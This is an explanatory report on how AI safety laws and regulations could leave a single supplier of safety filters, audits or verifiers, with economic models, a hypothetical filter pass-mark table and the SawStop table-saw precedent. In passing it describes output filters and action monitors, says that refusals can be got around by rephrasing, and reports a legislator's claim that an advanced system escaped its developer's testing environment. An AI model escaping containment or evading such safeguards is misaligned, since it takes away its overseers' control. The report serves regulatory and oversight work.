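# How AI safety mandates affect competition and how to draft them so that no single supplier controls compliance

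## What AI safety rules require and who can supply compliance

An AI safety mandate is a legal duty on companies that develop or deploy AI systems to reduce stated risks, for example by testing a model before release, adding safeguards to it or hiring an outside reviewer. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is pending. Each duty creates demand for people or products that help companies comply, such as engineers who can run the tests, software that blocks dangerous answers or an auditor willing to sign a report. If only one company can meet that demand, the law has created a monopoly.

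An AI safety mandate could leave only one company able to supply compliance, for example if a legislature ordered every developer to install a safeguard that only that company makes. No AI safety law on the books in December 2026 requires developers to use a particular alignment technique or product. The risk lies mostly in the regulations, standards and approvals that these laws call for, where officials and private bodies fill in the detail.

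### Alignment and safety layers

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend, and to keep it from causing harm. Much of it takes place during training, when the developer rewards good responses and penalises bad ones. This adjusts the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) until the model usually refuses, for example, to explain how to culture a pathogen. Training makes such refusals more likely but does not guarantee them, and people who try enough phrasings sometimes get past them.

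Developers therefore add safety layers, which are components or procedures around the model. A common one is the output filter, in which a second, smaller model estimates how likely each draft answer is to be dangerous and withholds it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones. For AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending payments or editing files, a developer can use an action monitor, a program that checks each proposed step and holds the risky ones until a person approves them.

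In the summer of 2026, legislators began to discuss containment, which means running a model on machines with no open route to outside networks. In a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin cited an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. A month later, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted containment language in the federal FRONTIER Act, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

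Developers normally do alignment training in-house because it changes the model's weights. An output filter needs only the text that goes in and comes out, so an outside firm can sell one to any number of developers. A law requiring filters would therefore create a market for them, whereas a law requiring a training method might create no market but could still favour whoever had patented the method.

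### Four places where one supplier can take hold

A safety law can leave only one developer able to sell AI, even if nobody sells a safety product. This would happen if the law allowed the release only of models that withstand every attempt, in an official test, to extract instructions for a biological weapon, and only one developer's model passed. The cost of compliance can have the same effect more slowly. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, and 20 percent at a company with sales of $100 million.

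If a rule requires an output filter with a detection rate that only one vendor's filter achieves, many developers can stay in business, but all of them must buy from that vendor. This gives the vendor power over price. If the filter runs on the vendor's servers, it also exposes every answer it screens to the vendor, which is awkward for developers when the vendor also develops models and competes for the same customers.

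Patents and standards can limit competition even when a market has many suppliers. Ten firms might each write their own filter and still need a licence from one company because the official technical standard incorporates its patented method. Lawyers call such a patent standard-essential. Whoever decides on revisions to the standard can also move the requirement towards one firm's technology after everyone else has built to the old version.

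Finally, an approved verifier is a body whose report or certificate the law requires. It need not sell any technology to have power over developers, because they cannot lawfully operate without its work. A long queue at a single verifier can therefore delay a release as effectively as a ban. Illinois's compulsory audits create demand for verifiers, as would the FRONTIER Act's requirement that the largest developers hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

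A drafter has to check each of these places separately, because there may be many competitors in one and few in another. Five competing developers may all depend on one filter, or on filters from five vendors that all pay the same patent holder. One company may also hold more than one position. If a developer owned the essential patent, its rivals would have to pay it royalties to compete with it.

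How much a sole supplier can charge depends on what it costs a developer to go without. In Illinois, the civil penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that failed to retain a verifier would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, or as much as $365 million over a year, and the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. Heavy penalties are a reasonable way to enforce a safety duty, but they also raise the price a sole supplier can charge, so drafters have reason to check how many suppliers exist before setting the fine.

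### Rules in force and rules pending

The American rules are similar. Illinois's law follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) also found the three laws very similar, except that only Illinois requires audits. All three focus on catastrophic risk, as does the FRONTIER Act, which defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of several listed forms, including help with a biological or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

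The central requirement in each American text is that the developer write its own frontier AI framework, a document setting out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Bill text from the New York State Senate requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" this framework, and the federal bill uses the same words. The states have added safety incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, also found in the discussion draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act.

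The EU's AI Act applies more broadly, requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply.

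| Rule | Main demands | Outside review | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; for systemic risk also evaluation, mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No general duty to hire an auditor; the European Commission can evaluate models | Duties apply since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
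| EU Code of Practice | Written safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk | External evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Published framework, model transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Not compulsory | Signed September 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework, transparency and incident reports | Not compulsory | Signed December 2025, later amended; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
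| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework, transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection | Annual independent audit | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Published framework, transparency and incident reports; emergency orders | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Introduced July 23, 2026; not enacted |

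Among American laws already enacted, only Illinois's requires a developer to buy a service from an outside party, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) places that requirement in the second of the law's two phases. New York may follow, as a bill before its State Senate and Assembly concerns third-party verification that a developer has complied with its framework.

The federal bill's sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, because any bill that has not passed both houses lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral on July 23 to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and no later step as of September. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that House committees had approved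 over the summer had reached the floor. The outgoing Republican-led Congress has declined to pass legislation restricting AI, and Democrats plan to introduce many new bills once they take control in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

If they succeed with the same text, the table will get shorter. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's two lead sponsors, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. This could both help and harm competition. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than several, which helps smaller developers most. But a federal specification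 that happened to favour one supplier would bind the whole country, and no state would have a different rule to compare it with.

### How closely the rules dictate the method

Regulators can write a safety duty in three broad ways. A performance standard states the result a company must reach and leaves the method open. A design standard prescribes the method, component or technology. A management-based rule requires a company to write, follow and review its own plan for controlling a risk.

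The three state laws are mainly management-based, which largely explains why none of them has created a sole supplier of safety technology. A developer's own staff can write the framework and choose the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act is also mainly management-based, but it adds a performance element for the largest developers. Their verifiers must judge whether risk mitigation is adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets no numerical threshold for that test and prescribes no method for meeting it.

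The EU comes closest to prescribing a method. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but any competent team can run these tests. The Code of Practice gives examples of safeguards that providers may choose from, including filtering inputs and outputs and training a model to refuse certain requests.

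King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the absence of detailed technical standards one of the FRONTIER Act's best features. He argues that criteria suited to today's models will fit later ones badly, and that the model itself may stop being the right thing to regulate. This is a sound argument for keeping such standards out of the statute. It also supports the case for competition, since a safeguard written into law would keep its protected market long after something better had arrived. After enactment, however, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for every developer's framework, and would then review them at least once a year. Those requirements could stay as general as the statute or could specify a filter in detail. The bill would require an annual report on competition among verifiers,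 but it would not require anyone to assess how many companies could supply what the minimum requirements called for.

Less formal pressure could also narrow developers' choice of safeguards. Under the federal bill, a developer's framework must explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted" industry approaches and best practices, and a patented technique can become widely accepted. Verifiers would recommend corrective actions and then give the developer a signed opinion on whether its response was adequate. The developer would have to include that opinion in its report to the Under Secretary. It could choose a different safeguard from the one its verifier had in mind, but it would have to make the case for it. Similarly, in the EU, a provider may rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, while one that departs from the Code must show that its alternative is adequate, which takes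 time and legal work.

The emergency power in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is the most direct way a particular safeguard could become mandatory. If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model, and could define the restriction by the presence or absence of "specified safeguards or security measures". A company might then be able to keep its model on the market only by installing a particular safeguard. The order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and those acting with them, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Still, a developer facing penalties of up to $10 million a day would have little bargaining power if only one firm sold the specified safeguard.

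## Checking whether a draft rule would leave one supplier

A drafter can usually estimate, before a rule takes effect, whether only one firm could meet it or sell the safeguard it requires. A rule can leave a sole supplier in several ways. Compliance may cost so much that only one firm could earn the money back in that market. The rule may burden the leading firm less than its rivals, or one firm may control something the others need to comply. The pass mark may also be set just above the scores of all products but one.

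### How many firms can pay a fixed cost

A fixed compliance cost, such as the cost of running a test laboratory, does not grow with sales. A firm stays in business only if its earnings from customers cover its fixed costs, and those earnings depend on how many rivals it has. Economists commonly use the Cournot model to calculate this relationship.

Suppose that n identical firms sell the same service. Each decides how much to sell, and the price P then depends on the total quantity Q through a straight demand line, P = a − bQ. Here a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is the rate at which the price falls as the total rises. Each unit costs c to supply. If every firm chooses its best output given what the others sell, each sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)), and the price exceeds unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's earnings before fixed costs:

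(a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

Let (a − c)²/b, which measures the size of the market, be $100 billion a year. The last column of the table shows the buyers' gain, which is the most they would have paid minus what they pay.

| Firms | Each firm's earnings before fixed costs | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.0 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2 | $11.1 billion | $22.2 billion |
| 3 | $6.3 billion | $28.1 billion |
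| 4 | $4.0 billion | $32.0 billion |
| 5 | $2.8 billion | $34.7 billion |

If each firm has a fixed cost of $4 billion a year, the market supports four firms, which just break even. At $11 billion it supports two, and at $12 billion only one. The increase from $11 billion to $12 billion is only 9 percent, but buyers lose $9.7 billion a year and the surviving firm's annual profit rises from $0.1 billion to $13 billion.

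The fixed cost in the formula includes everything a firm must spend regardless of its sales, and for an AI developer most of that is likely to be research and training. A testing programme that cost $20 million a year would leave room for 69 firms if it were the only fixed cost. But if two firms each had other fixed costs of $11.1 billion, the same programme would drive one of them out, because each earns $11.11 billion before fixed costs. A drafter therefore needs to know both what the rule costs and how close the weakest firm is to breaking even.

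These figures are invented, and the model is crude. Real developers differ in size, and smaller ones usually reach their limit first. Their products differ too, so a firm with loyal customers in one niche may survive a cost that would drive it out in the model. Investors may also fund losses for years. But if identical firms compete by cutting prices, two are enough to push the price down to unit cost, and then any fixed cost leaves room for only one. The model is better at showing that the number of firms can drop suddenly than at predicting where the drop will happen.

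It also contains an argument for the monopoly. When two firms each pay $11 billion, buyers and firms together gain $22.4 billion. When one firm pays $12 billion, the total gain is $25.5 billion, because nobody duplicates the compliance work. But the firm keeps more than half of that, and the total excludes any effect on innovation. Corrigan (2025) notes in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that AT&T invented the answering machine during its telephone monopoly but chose not to release it for fear of harming its existing business. A sole supplier of safeguards could have similar reasons to hold back a better safeguard.

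### A rule that costs rivals more

In the example above, the surviving firm is almost $13 billion a year better off under the more costly rule, so a firm that expected to survive would have good reason to lobby for it.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why that strategy can work better than predatory pricing. In predatory pricing, a firm cuts its prices to drive rivals out, losing money now in the hope of profit later. If it raises its rivals' costs instead, it can profit at once, even if every rival survives, because they cut their output and the market price rises. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

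Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small ones, each of which produces until the cost of one more unit (its marginal cost) equals that price. When a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, they supply less, and the dominant firm can sell its usual quantity for more. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which happens when

ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)s)) > ΔAC

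Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and s measure how strongly buyers cut their purchases and how strongly the small firms expand when the price rises. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and s is 2. A rule that adds $2 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by $1, and the dominant firm gains if its own cost per unit rises by less than that. If buyers find it harder to do without the product, so that ε is 0.25, the price rises by $1.60.

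A rule can have this effect even if it is worded the same for everyone. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of the Pennington case, in which an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for large firms that relied on machinery. An AI law might do the same if it required a person to review every answer that a filter flags. The developer with the most accurate filter would need the fewest reviewers, and its rivals would spend more on each answer they sold.

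Salop and Scheffman concentrated on costs that rise with output. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, extend the argument to fixed costs and examine the range over which raising them is profitable. A safety law can impose both a fixed cost, such as a required laboratory, and a cost that rises with output, such as a required check on every answer.

A firm that benefits from a rule may still be right that the public needs it. Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that buyers can be better off at a higher price if the product becomes worth more to them, and making a product safer can do that. Support from the whole industry does not show that a rule is harmless to competition. If entry is difficult, a rule that raises every firm's costs can also raise every firm's profits, provided that marginal costs rise more than average costs and buyers have few alternatives. Comparing the rule's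 cost per unit of sales at the firm proposing it with the cost at each competitor is a better check than looking at who supports the rule.

### Control of something every developer needs

A firm can also hold back rivals by controlling something they have to buy. *Exclusion and Antitrust*, a 1987 article, describes an allegation that Alcoa contracted with several electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from rival aluminium makers. Alcoa bought no electricity from those utilities. It allegedly paid them to raise its rivals' costs, which would let it charge more for aluminium.

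Owning the supplier has a similar effect. If a developer owned the only approved filter, it could raise the filter's price to other developers, which economists call a price squeeze. It would lose some filter sales, but it could gain more from customers who left those developers for its own model.

Corrigan identifies four inputs through which large technology companies can already put pressure on smaller AI developers: computing power, data, access to models and distribution. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together held about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing market when Corrigan wrote in May 2025. Microsoft raised the price of access to its Bing search data shortly before DuckDuckGo, a competitor that relied on the data, launched its own AI search product.

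A compulsory filter would be a fifth such input, and a harder one to avoid. A developer that finds computing too expensive can train a smaller model or adapt one whose weights are public, but it would have no similar alternative to a filter that the law requires.

Having two suppliers may not help a developer that has already chosen one. Corrigan notes that cloud customers find it expensive to move because the services do not work together and some providers charge for taking data out. A filter that engineers have built into every part of a product could be just as hard to replace. The drafter should therefore ask what switching would cost, as well as how many suppliers exist.

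### Whether the rule falls on the model or the application

Many companies sell applications built on another company's AI model, so a safety rule can apply to the company that builds the model, the company that adapts it, or both. There are two formal models of how that choice affects safety and profits.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a generalist firm, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist firm, which adapts it to one use. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to share revenue, the generalist sets the technology's initial safety level, and the specialist can raise it. Revenue is proportional to the final safety level, and each firm's cost grows with the square of the amount of safety it adds.

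In the worked example, the firms share revenue equally when there is no rule. The generalist brings safety to 0.25 on an arbitrary scale, the specialist raises it to 0.50, and each earns 0.1875. The regulator then imposes a minimum of 0.49 on the specialist alone. Final safety falls to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded that minimum without the rule.

The rule reduces what the generalist loses by doing less safety work. Without the rule, any cut in that work lowers the safety of the final product by the same amount, and so lowers revenue. The rule forces the specialist to make up the shortfall or leave the market. The generalist therefore does just enough to keep the specialist in business, and the new bargain gives the generalist about 88 percent of the revenue. Its profit almost doubles, to 0.37, while the specialist's falls to zero.

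A loss of 0.01 is small, but the same formulas can produce larger losses. If the firms kept to an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 would lower safety, and one just above 0.375 would lower it by almost a quarter. The paper proves that, with these cost functions and one measure of safety, some weak minimum on the specialist lowers safety whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. Setting minimums for both firms can raise safety. With 0.5 for the generalist and 1.0 for the specialist, final safety doubles to 1.0 and each firm earns 0.25, because neither can leave the work to the other.

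The specialist's zero profit is the important result for competition. A rule aimed only at applications can shift money to the company that supplies the underlying model, and a specialist with no profit has no margin to cover unexpected compliance costs. However, the economic model includes only one generalist, and a specialist that could switch to a second would presumably get a better deal.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no such backfiring. In the model, one provider supplies at least two similar, competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The provider invests in safety first. Each firm then negotiates a fee for access, decides how much safety work to add, and competes for customers. Safety work reduces accidents, with diminishing returns, and in the basic version only the firms bear the cost of accidents.

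In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces total safety investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues' generalist settles its share of revenue before deciding how much to invest, while Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after investing and so earns less if its AI model is less safe.

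The danger in Tsoy's model is that a rule that is too strict leaves firms with no safety provider. Each extra unit of safety work raises the fees a provider can charge by less than the one before, but adds the same amount to its costs. If the required minimum is set too high, the only provider can no longer make a profit and leaves the market.

An appendix sketches a market with several providers. Safety investment stays the same, but fees fall because each firm can threaten to switch providers. Competing providers would therefore seem to have less profit to cover the cost of a strict rule, so a standard that a lone provider could afford might drive out one of several. If switching were completely free, price competition would eliminate the providers' profits, and the market would return to a single provider.

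A legislator cannot use either model to decide how strict a real rule should be. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, the main concern of the American laws, and assumes perfect enforcement and firms with identical costs. Both models start with a single upstream company, so they cannot show how a competitive market would shrink to one supplier. They are still a reason to estimate profits separately for companies that build AI models and companies that adapt them, since a rule on either group can change the other's profits.

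### A pass mark that only one product reaches

Suppose a draft rule requires every developer to use a filter that blocks at least 99 percent of prohibited requests and refuses at most 1 percent of ordinary ones. The rule names no product, and four invented suppliers offer filters:

| Supplier | Prohibited requests blocked | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| B | 98.7% | 0.5% |
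| C | 99.2% | 1.8% |
| D | 97.9% | 0.4% |

Only A passes. B and D block too little, and C refuses too many ordinary requests. The rule looks neutral between vendors, but it gives A a monopoly. Small changes to either number produce a different market:

| Must block at least | May refuse at most 0.5% | May refuse at most 1% | May refuse at most 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | B, D | A, B, D | A, B, C, D |
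| 98.5% | B | A, B | A, B, C |
| 99% | None | A | A, C |
| 99.5% | None | None | None |

If the limits were 98.5 and 0.5 percent, B would have the monopoly. A supplier that helps write the rule can therefore gain a great deal by changing a limit by half a percentage point.

Puller (2006) studied firms that innovate partly to influence where a regulator sets a standard. A firm that demonstrates a better technology may face a stricter rule itself, which discourages it from innovating. But if the stricter rule costs its rivals more, the firm may want to innovate. Its choice depends on which effect is larger. Setting the pass mark at the best score on the market could therefore encourage better filters, but it also gives the leader a reason to push for a mark that only its product can reach.

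Relaxing the mark reduces safety, because A lets through 6 of every 1,000 prohibited requests and B lets through 13. If even one of those requests could help someone build a biological weapon, the public might reasonably accept a monopoly to get the better filter. If most of them concern minor offences, having a second supplier may be worth more than blocking the extra 7. The drafter has to make that choice openly or redraft the rule so that it does not arise.

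Before doing either, the drafter should check whether the scores fairly represent what each supplier can do, because each row of the first table shows a filter's results at only one threshold setting. B refuses 0.5 percent of ordinary requests when the rule allows 1 percent. It could lower its threshold, block more of everything, and perhaps reach 99 percent with refusals still under the limit. C could raise its threshold and block less. The regulator should ask each supplier for results across a range of settings.

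Chance also affects the count. Suppose the regulator tests each filter on 1,000 prohibited prompts. Near the pass mark, the standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. This is how far a score typically strays from the true rate by luck, and B fell short by about the same amount. A filter whose true rate was 99 percent would miss the mark about four times in ten, and would score 98.7 percent or less about one time in five.

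A could also fail. If its true rates are 99.4 and 0.6 percent, and the regulator also uses 1,000 ordinary prompts, A will fail at least one of the two tests about one time in twelve, which might leave no lawful filter on the market. Testing with 10,000 prompts of each kind would cut the standard error to about 0.1 percentage points, if the prompts really are different. Ten thousand rewordings of the same fifty requests would give much less information.

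### A checklist for a draft

A drafter can check for all of these problems in seven steps:

1. List every route to compliance, including safeguards that developers could build themselves, other technologies that fit the wording, and any safe harbour (a stated way of complying that the law accepts as sufficient).
2. For each route, count the suppliers that would pass today, and note any that are within the test's margin of error.
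3. Remove suppliers that are not independent because they share an owner, resell the same product or rely on a competitor's model.
4. Find out who holds patents that the route requires, and whether every supplier can get a licence.
5. Compare the suppliers' combined capacity on the start date with what all the covered developers will need. Then take away the largest supplier and compare again.
6. Ask how long the next supplier would need to enter, including time for testing and approval.
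7. Add the rule's fixed cost to what the weakest viable developer already spends, and compare the cost per unit of sales at the firms that support the rule with the cost at their rivals.

The third step can change the result. Suppose the regulator relaxes the blocking requirement to 98.5 percent, so that A and B both pass. If B built its filter by adapting a model that it licenses from A, then A can raise the licence fee or end the licence, since, as Corrigan points out, companies that supply models have full discretion over their terms. In practice, the rule would leave one supplier even though both filters are approved.

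Limited capacity can have much the same effect even when the suppliers are independent. Suppose developers need to screen 10 billion answers a day, and A can handle 8 billion and B 3 billion, so developers cannot comply without both. Even B, the smaller company, can charge a very high price for the 2 billion answers A cannot handle, and A can do the same for the 7 billion B cannot handle. A reasonable minimum is that developers could still comply if the largest supplier withdrew.

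The start date matters because customers tend to stay with their first supplier. If the rule takes effect in six months and B needs nine to gain approval, A will be the only supplier for three months, and in that time every covered developer will have to sign a contract with A and build its filter into their products. Starting three months later might reduce safety only slightly and give developers a choice from the beginning.

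Suppliers will not always answer these questions honestly. A has reason to say that nobody else can meet the standard, and B has reason to promise that it will meet it soon. The regulator can rely less on their claims by running the same test on every filter and asking developers, who will have to pay, which products they would buy. If the rule would still leave only one supplier, the drafter can change the requirement, delay it until a second supplier is ready, or settle the licensing terms before the rule takes effect.

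### How official competition reviews compare

The best-known general checklist for governments assessing how regulation affects competition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Competition Assessment* (2009), which the OECD replaced in 2019, asks governments to look for policies that limit the number or range of market participants, what participants can do, their incentives to compete, or the choices and information available to consumers. A policy restricts competition "unduly" if it does so more than its public purpose requires, once officials have considered feasible alternatives and their cost.

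The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017) divides the work into a simple initial review and a full assessment if that review raises significant concerns. It advises officials to consider competition well before a rule nears its final form. This need not be expensive. The toolkit cites an earlier finding that 15 US regulatory impact analyses cost $10 million and led to changes worth about $10 billion, but those analyses covered all the effects of the regulations, so they are only indirect evidence for the value of checking competition.

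National versions follow the same pattern. Under guidance from the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC, 2020), departments should apply four similar questions from the competition authority's checklist. The *Competition Impact Assessment Checklist* from Singapore's CCCS lists more specific warning signs, including exclusive rights for one seller, purchases from a single source, licensing schemes, and significantly higher entry costs.

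The invented screening rule should raise a concern under the first OECD heading because it limits the number of suppliers. But an official who read only the text might miss the problem, since the rule grants no exclusive right and names no company, and the problem appears only when someone compares the pass mark with the scores. The seven steps above therefore work best as a technical supplement to the general checklists, which also cover restrictions that have little to do with safety technology, such as limits on advertising.

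Competition agencies can help with the comparison, and the OECD recommends involving them or other officials with competition expertise. The agencies know how to judge whether suppliers are independent and how quickly others could enter the market. They are less able to judge whether a filter that blocks 98.7 percent of prohibited requests is safe enough, so the safety regulator has to supply the test results and decide how much risk is acceptable.

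Two US initiatives in 2025 gave competition agencies a larger part in reviewing regulation. The Justice Department created an Anticompetitive Regulations Task Force in March. In April, Executive Order 14267 told federal agencies to identify regulations that create monopolies, raise unnecessary barriers to entry, or impose licensing or accreditation requirements that unduly limit competition. Agencies had to consult the Federal Trade Commission and the Attorney General. These criteria would suit an AI safety rule well, but the order set up a review of existing regulations and did not require agencies to count suppliers before issuing a new one.

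The US Consumer Product Safety Act requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to consider harm to competition before it issues a safety rule for household goods under section 9. The Commission must make findings on ways to achieve the rule's purpose while minimising that harm, consistent with public health and safety. It must also find that the rule is the least burdensome one that would prevent or adequately reduce the risk. A court can strike down the rule if substantial evidence does not support these findings.

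A similar clause in the FRONTIER Act could cover the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. A regulator with a duty to make findings must still decide what to do when one company owns the safest available technology. The Commission faced this problem when it proposed a safety rule for table saws.

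## Earlier safety rules that favoured one company's technology

### SawStop and the table-saw rule

Table saw users push wood, often by hand, into a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table. In 1999 Steve Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, designed a saw whose blade stops when it touches skin. The saw puts a small voltage on the blade. When a finger changes the current, the saw jams a piece of aluminium into the teeth, stopping the blade in less than five milliseconds. Adler (2017), a commissioner who supported making such protection compulsory, recounts in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* that Gass spent several years trying to license the invention to saw makers. He failed, and in 2004 he and two colleagues began making saws under the name SawStop.

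By then they had petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), in April 2003, to require that saws cut a person no deeper than an eighth of an inch at an approach speed of one foot per second. The petition named no technology. The CPSC opened a rulemaking in 2011, published a proposal in 2017 and revised it in 2023.

The revised proposal, CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), allowed a cut of at most 3.5 millimetres when a probe representing a finger meets the blade at 1 metre per second. The limit came from medical evidence. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which writes product-safety standards, had put the boundary between simple and complex finger wounds at 4 millimetres. CPSC staff subtracted half a millimetre for the outer skin, which the probe lacks.

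The CPSC estimated that the rule would prevent or reduce the severity of 49,176 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. Those benefits are a little too high, because staff assumed that the technology would eliminate 90 percent of injury costs but used 100 percent to calculate the totals. At 90 percent, the range is about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, which is still large. But the rule would also more than double the price of the cheapest saws, to $400 or more, and reduce total sales by 17 to 50 percent.

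Judged only against the pass mark, at least two suppliers and probably three had designs that could pass the test. When CPSC staff tested a SawStop saw, it cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe. A Bosch saw, which uses a small explosive charge to drop the blade below the table, cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres into it. A third manufacturer, Felder, had a system that senses a hand before it reaches the blade and pulls the blade down with electromagnets.

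But few saw makers could have used the alternatives. In January 2017 the U.S. International Trade Commission barred imports of the Bosch saw because it infringed two SawStop patents. Felder offered its system only on a saw that cost more than $25,000, while about four-fifths of the table saws sold in the United States were bench saws, with prices starting at $129. A maker of ordinary saws would have had to license SawStop's technology, invent its own and hope that it did not infringe, or leave the market. Licensing would have meant paying a competitor, since SawStop also makes saws and equips all of them with the brake.

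A performance standard can therefore favour one firm if its patents cover the methods that work. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, predicted in *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that the CPSC's proposed rule would push most, if not all, small table-saw makers out of the market. The CPSC accepted that some firms would leave and that suppliers of the technology might have significant market power for a time. It expected the rule to encourage new designs and proposed to wait 36 months before enforcing it, although the law normally allows at most 180 days. It had no authority to make SawStop license its patents or to control SawStop's prices.

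The commissioners voted 3–1 in October 2023 to publish the revised proposal. The CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023) include statements from both sides. Peter Feldman, who voted against the proposal, pointed out that SawStop held more than 100 related patents and that the CPSC did not know the status of most of them, who else held patents, or on what terms anyone would license them. He said the agency risked creating a monopoly because it had "shrugged its shoulders at the possibility".

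Richard Trumka, who voted in favour, thought even the three-year delay was too long, because it would mean about 150,000 more injuries. Gass had gone from idea to prototype in less than a month, and Trumka saw no reason for large manufacturers to need years. Several had worked on the problem in a joint venture and might already own usable technology. He suspected they were holding it back because they feared that selling a safer saw would help people injured by their other saws to sue. There is some support for his suspicion, since manufacturers, according to Adler, voted down UL's attempts to put the same kind of protection into its voluntary standard, most recently in 2016.

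In the 2003 petition, SawStop's founders pledged to charge a royalty of no more than 8 percent of a saw's wholesale price, and they later said they would license the technology to anyone once the rule was final. Adler put the royalty at about $37 to $57 on a typical bench saw and $30 million to $35 million a year in total, which is small compared with the cost of the injuries. He opposed making the rule conditional on FRAND terms (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory licensing). He argued that the CPSC had no power to impose them and that disputes over what was fair could last for years, whereas staff could use a fixed 8 percent in their calculations.

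Nobody had made the pledge binding, which weakens this argument. Adler himself called it an open question whether the CPSC should seek a firmer commitment. The German group TTS Tooltechnic Systems bought SawStop in 2017. In February 2024 SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, offered to give up one patent to the public once the rule was in place. Feldman and Dziak (2024) report in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that Howard told a hearing he knew of no other patent that would stop rivals from developing such technology. "We are not a gatekeeper," he said. When commissioners pressed him to commit to licensing, he called the topic moot. In May SawStop sued Felder over three other patents.

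The lawsuit against Felder weakened the case for the rule. Staff had cited Felder's system as evidence that competing technology was emerging, but saw makers now could not rely on that system until a court ruled. Filing a lawsuit does not prove that Felder copied anything, however, and Feldman and Dziak were critics of SawStop.

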